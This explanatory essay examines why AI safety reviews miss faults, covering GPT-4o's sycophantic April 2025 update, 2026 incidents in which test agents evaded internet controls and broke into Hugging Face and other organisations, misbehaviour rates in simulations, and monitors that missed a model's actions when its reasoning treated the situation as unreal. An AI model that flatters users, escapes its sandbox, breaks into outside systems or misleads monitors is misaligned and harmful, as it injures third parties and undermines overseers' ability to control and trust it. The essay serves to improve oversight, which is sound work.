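| What went wrong | How it shows afterwards | What would fix it |
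|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the harm | The records contain no test of that behaviour | A new test |
| The test did not resemble use | Good scores, then bad behaviour in use | More realistic conditions |
| Someone overruled a warning | A concern raised before launch | A different rule about what can block a release |
| Time ran out | Unfinished tests, or fixes that nobody rechecked | A later launch |
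| The harm came before the review | Damage dated earlier than the release decision | An earlier check |

A company that mistakes one kind of failure for another may fix the wrong thing. If the furniture shop's assistant gives bad answers at Christmas because all its test questions came from July, doubling the number of July questions won't help.

### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that besides flattering people, the model fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

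OpenAI's review included an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
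| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought it slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether users liked it | They did |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and some were researching emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not made that research part of its launch process. The expert testers did not name the problem either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

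The A/B test was also badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval. OpenAI had added a reward based on the same ratings when it trained this version. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

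OpenAI then chose good numbers over a few experts' unease, which it later called "the wrong call". The warning was vague, and professional testers of model personality may well dislike something about most versions. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how seriously staff should have taken this warning. But the company could have waited a few days to find out what felt wrong, and it gave no reason to hurry in its account.

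Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault lasting five days could reach many of them.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also decided that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. This rule is the most useful change, because a sycophancy test will mostly catch sycophancy and the next fault may be something else.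 Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the rule works unless OpenAI reports launches it delayed because of a tester's doubts.

### If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model

If OpenAI had published the same update as open weights, it would have learned about the fault more slowly, because it could not have watched people use the model. Sunday night's new system prompt would not have reached anyone automatically. OpenAI could have posted the prompt and asked every business to copy it, and on Monday it could have recommended going back to the old weights. Some businesses would have missed the message, and others might have ignored it because users in the A/B test had liked the new version. A company selling an AI companion could have seen the flattery as an advantage.

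On the other hand, an openly released update would probably have spread more slowly. ChatGPT's users got the update without asking, whereas a furniture shop running its own copy could have kept the old version until it had tested the new one. Outside researchers could also have studied the faulty model for as long as they liked. An open release would probably have exposed fewer people in the first week, but it might have gone on exposing people for years, and OpenAI could not have stopped that.

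### Harm during the tests themselves

The incidents of summer 2026 were a different kind of failure, because the harm happened while companies were testing their models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during hacking exercises, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. A model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, so a check before sale would not have applied to it.

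OpenAI had warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the exercise did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the exercises, but the people leading that response did not know how much the agents had communicated with one another. The attack began within days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

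OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, dating from January. The models had not needed to escape, because the outside firm that built the exercises had mistakenly left the internet connection open, though it had told the models they had no internet access.

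In both companies' cases, the models were running with reduced safeguards, as is normal when testing a model's full ability. A capable model is therefore most dangerous during its own review, so someone has to check the test before it starts, including the environment, the instructions and the means of stopping it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The firms should confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and monitor the model in real time. They should also tell the model that it *should not* use the internet, rather than that it *cannot*, because the second statement may be false.

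Anthropic also has a rule to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and OpenAI's figures support it well. The test that led to the attack had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents kept trying to solve exercises that may have had no legitimate solution.

Models that stay inside a company need an early check for the same reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data. A review triggered by a launch would never cover this model, but the company's risk report does.

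### How Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm as very low. It still relied on that rating in its 24 July system card for Claude Opus 5. Six days later it disclosed the first three break-ins, and in its August risk report it raised the rating to low.

Anthropic gave an unusual reason for the rating in the September card for Mythos 5.1. It said that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but that the incidents had made it less certain. The company had learned that it knew less about its models' behaviour than it had thought, and it was right to let that affect the rating even though it had not found a new route to catastrophe.

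The change also shows how fragile the earlier rating was. At least one of the break-ins had happened before the February report, and nobody at Anthropic knew. Readers of the July card could not tell that the company had reviewed only a sample of the records from many of its tests. The new rating did not prevent the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Neither "low" nor "very low" has a number attached, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was.

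### Time pressure inside companies

The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Anthropic admitted in the model's system card that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, "under time pressure", to repair the software used to test it and to analyse the results. The company pointed out that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests, and that hurried staff might accept code they did not fully understand. It judged the risk small in this case because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own.

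That reasoning is slightly circular, because some of the evidence about Opus 4.6 came from tests it had helped repair. There is no evidence that it interfered with the tests, or that Anthropic missed the break-in because of haste. Still, with more time, Anthropic could have had a different model or a person check the repairs.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks for training its models faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty tasks. In April the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated the faulty ones only after fixing them. The pause was expensive, and it is a good example of a company choosing to slow down before an accident forced it to. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed Astra after the attack on Hugging Face.

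Haste can distort an investigation too. In July Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had written that they thought the internet was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment. It now thinks the models favoured evidence that let them continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. The company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which was fair to the victims, but its first account made the models look better than they were.

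### How well tests predict what models do

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed that Mythos 5 might behave this way. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

There had been one faint sign of trouble. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure instead of breaking rules. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake. As with GPT-4o, people's enjoyment of the model outweighed a weak sign of trouble. Here, though, the sign was a measured difference in test scores that might have been noise, so more testing could have helped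 show whether it was real.

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran its models through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment during other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
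| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column suggests that an earlier test of this kind could have singled out Mythos 5. But both columns concern recklessness, and they rank the models quite differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment in one simulation but did serious harm in a third of runs in the other. Every model in the table scored 0% in another simulation, based loosely on the Hugging Face attack.

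The scores also match the real incidents poorly. Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems in four runs, yet it has one of the lowest scores in the first column. The test can still be useful, because Opus 4.7 may have had more chances to do harm. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and that it does not know how often such situations arise in ordinary use. The scores are therefore better for finding faults than for forecasting how often they will occur. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make a score too high or too low.

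### Judging reviews without waiting for an accident

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the largest risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to assess nine companies for the summer edition. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies each got a C+ for risk assessment, the part closest to the reviews described here.

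The grades are useful for comparing effort, but they don't measure whether the effort works. The two highest-ranked companies both disclosed break-ins within weeks of the Index's publication. A company that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose, so these two may have looked harder and been more open about what they found. Or they may have had more incidents because their models were more capable.

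Part of the Index's evidence came from a survey that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The survey had six questions about outside testing before release and three about models used inside the company. The Index still identified the right weakness. Using evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, it advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, staff begin using a model widely. OpenAI adopted such a rule after the attack.

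Outsiders can also examine a company's argument directly. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The claim could still have been true, but METR found fault with the reasoning without waiting for a disaster to disprove the claim.

When a company's rules are ambiguous, it is difficult for anyone, including its own staff, to establish that a review failed. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

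### Whether monitoring catches what tests miss

Providers reply that no set of tests can cover everything, so they release models in stages and watch what happens, an approach called iterative deployment. The evidence for this reply from cases with known dates is mixed.

| Fault | Began | Company understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
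| OpenAI agents' unauthorised internet access | 26 May 2026 | 19–20 July 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

Monitoring worked well for GPT-4o because OpenAI was already watching and a huge number of users could complain. Staged release did not work well, because the small first stage, an A/B test, produced misleading results and OpenAI then rolled out the update to everyone in only two days. In the other two cases, no customers were involved, and the companies were slow to understand records they already had.

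Monitoring also works only where a company has turned it on. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' chats with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the filters on customers' traffic would not have revealed that gap.

Newer monitors may do better. Anthropic found that its latest real-time monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its models' break-ins, although the company already knew what to look for. An existing monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

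A proper test of the providers' reply would need a record of every serious fault, including those in models that never went on sale. Each entry would include when the fault began, when and how someone found it, how many people it affected, and whether anyone had raised a concern beforehand. Companies would also have to count the concerns that came to nothing, since otherwise every decision to overrule a concern would look like a mistake in hindsight. Before each launch, they could write down how often they expect a given fault, then compare that with the rate in a random sample of real use. The furniture shop could do this easily. If its tests predicted wrong delivery dates in 2% of answers and customers get them in 6%, the tests did not resemble real use.

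Companies have published little of the information needed to judge a review. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test its first search of 141,006 runs covered. The search found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the runs actually had an open internet connection.

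Records of known faults also leave out undiscovered ones, but comparing two searches can help estimate how many remain. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* incidents, with *c* in common, the true total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and a later search of about 481 million records found four, including the same three. The formula gives an unreliable estimate here because the numbers are tiny and the searches were not independent. Its result, 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, would mean that none remain, but both searches relied on AI to read the records, so both could miss an incident that misleads an AI reader. METR has agreed to investigate separately, with wide access to Anthropic's records and staff.

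Planting a fault would be a more direct check. Anthropic has already trained a model on 80 flawed practice tasks, and that model cheats and attacks simulated systems far more readily than the company's released models do. The company could present such a model to its own reviewers as an ordinary release candidate and see whether they stop the launch.
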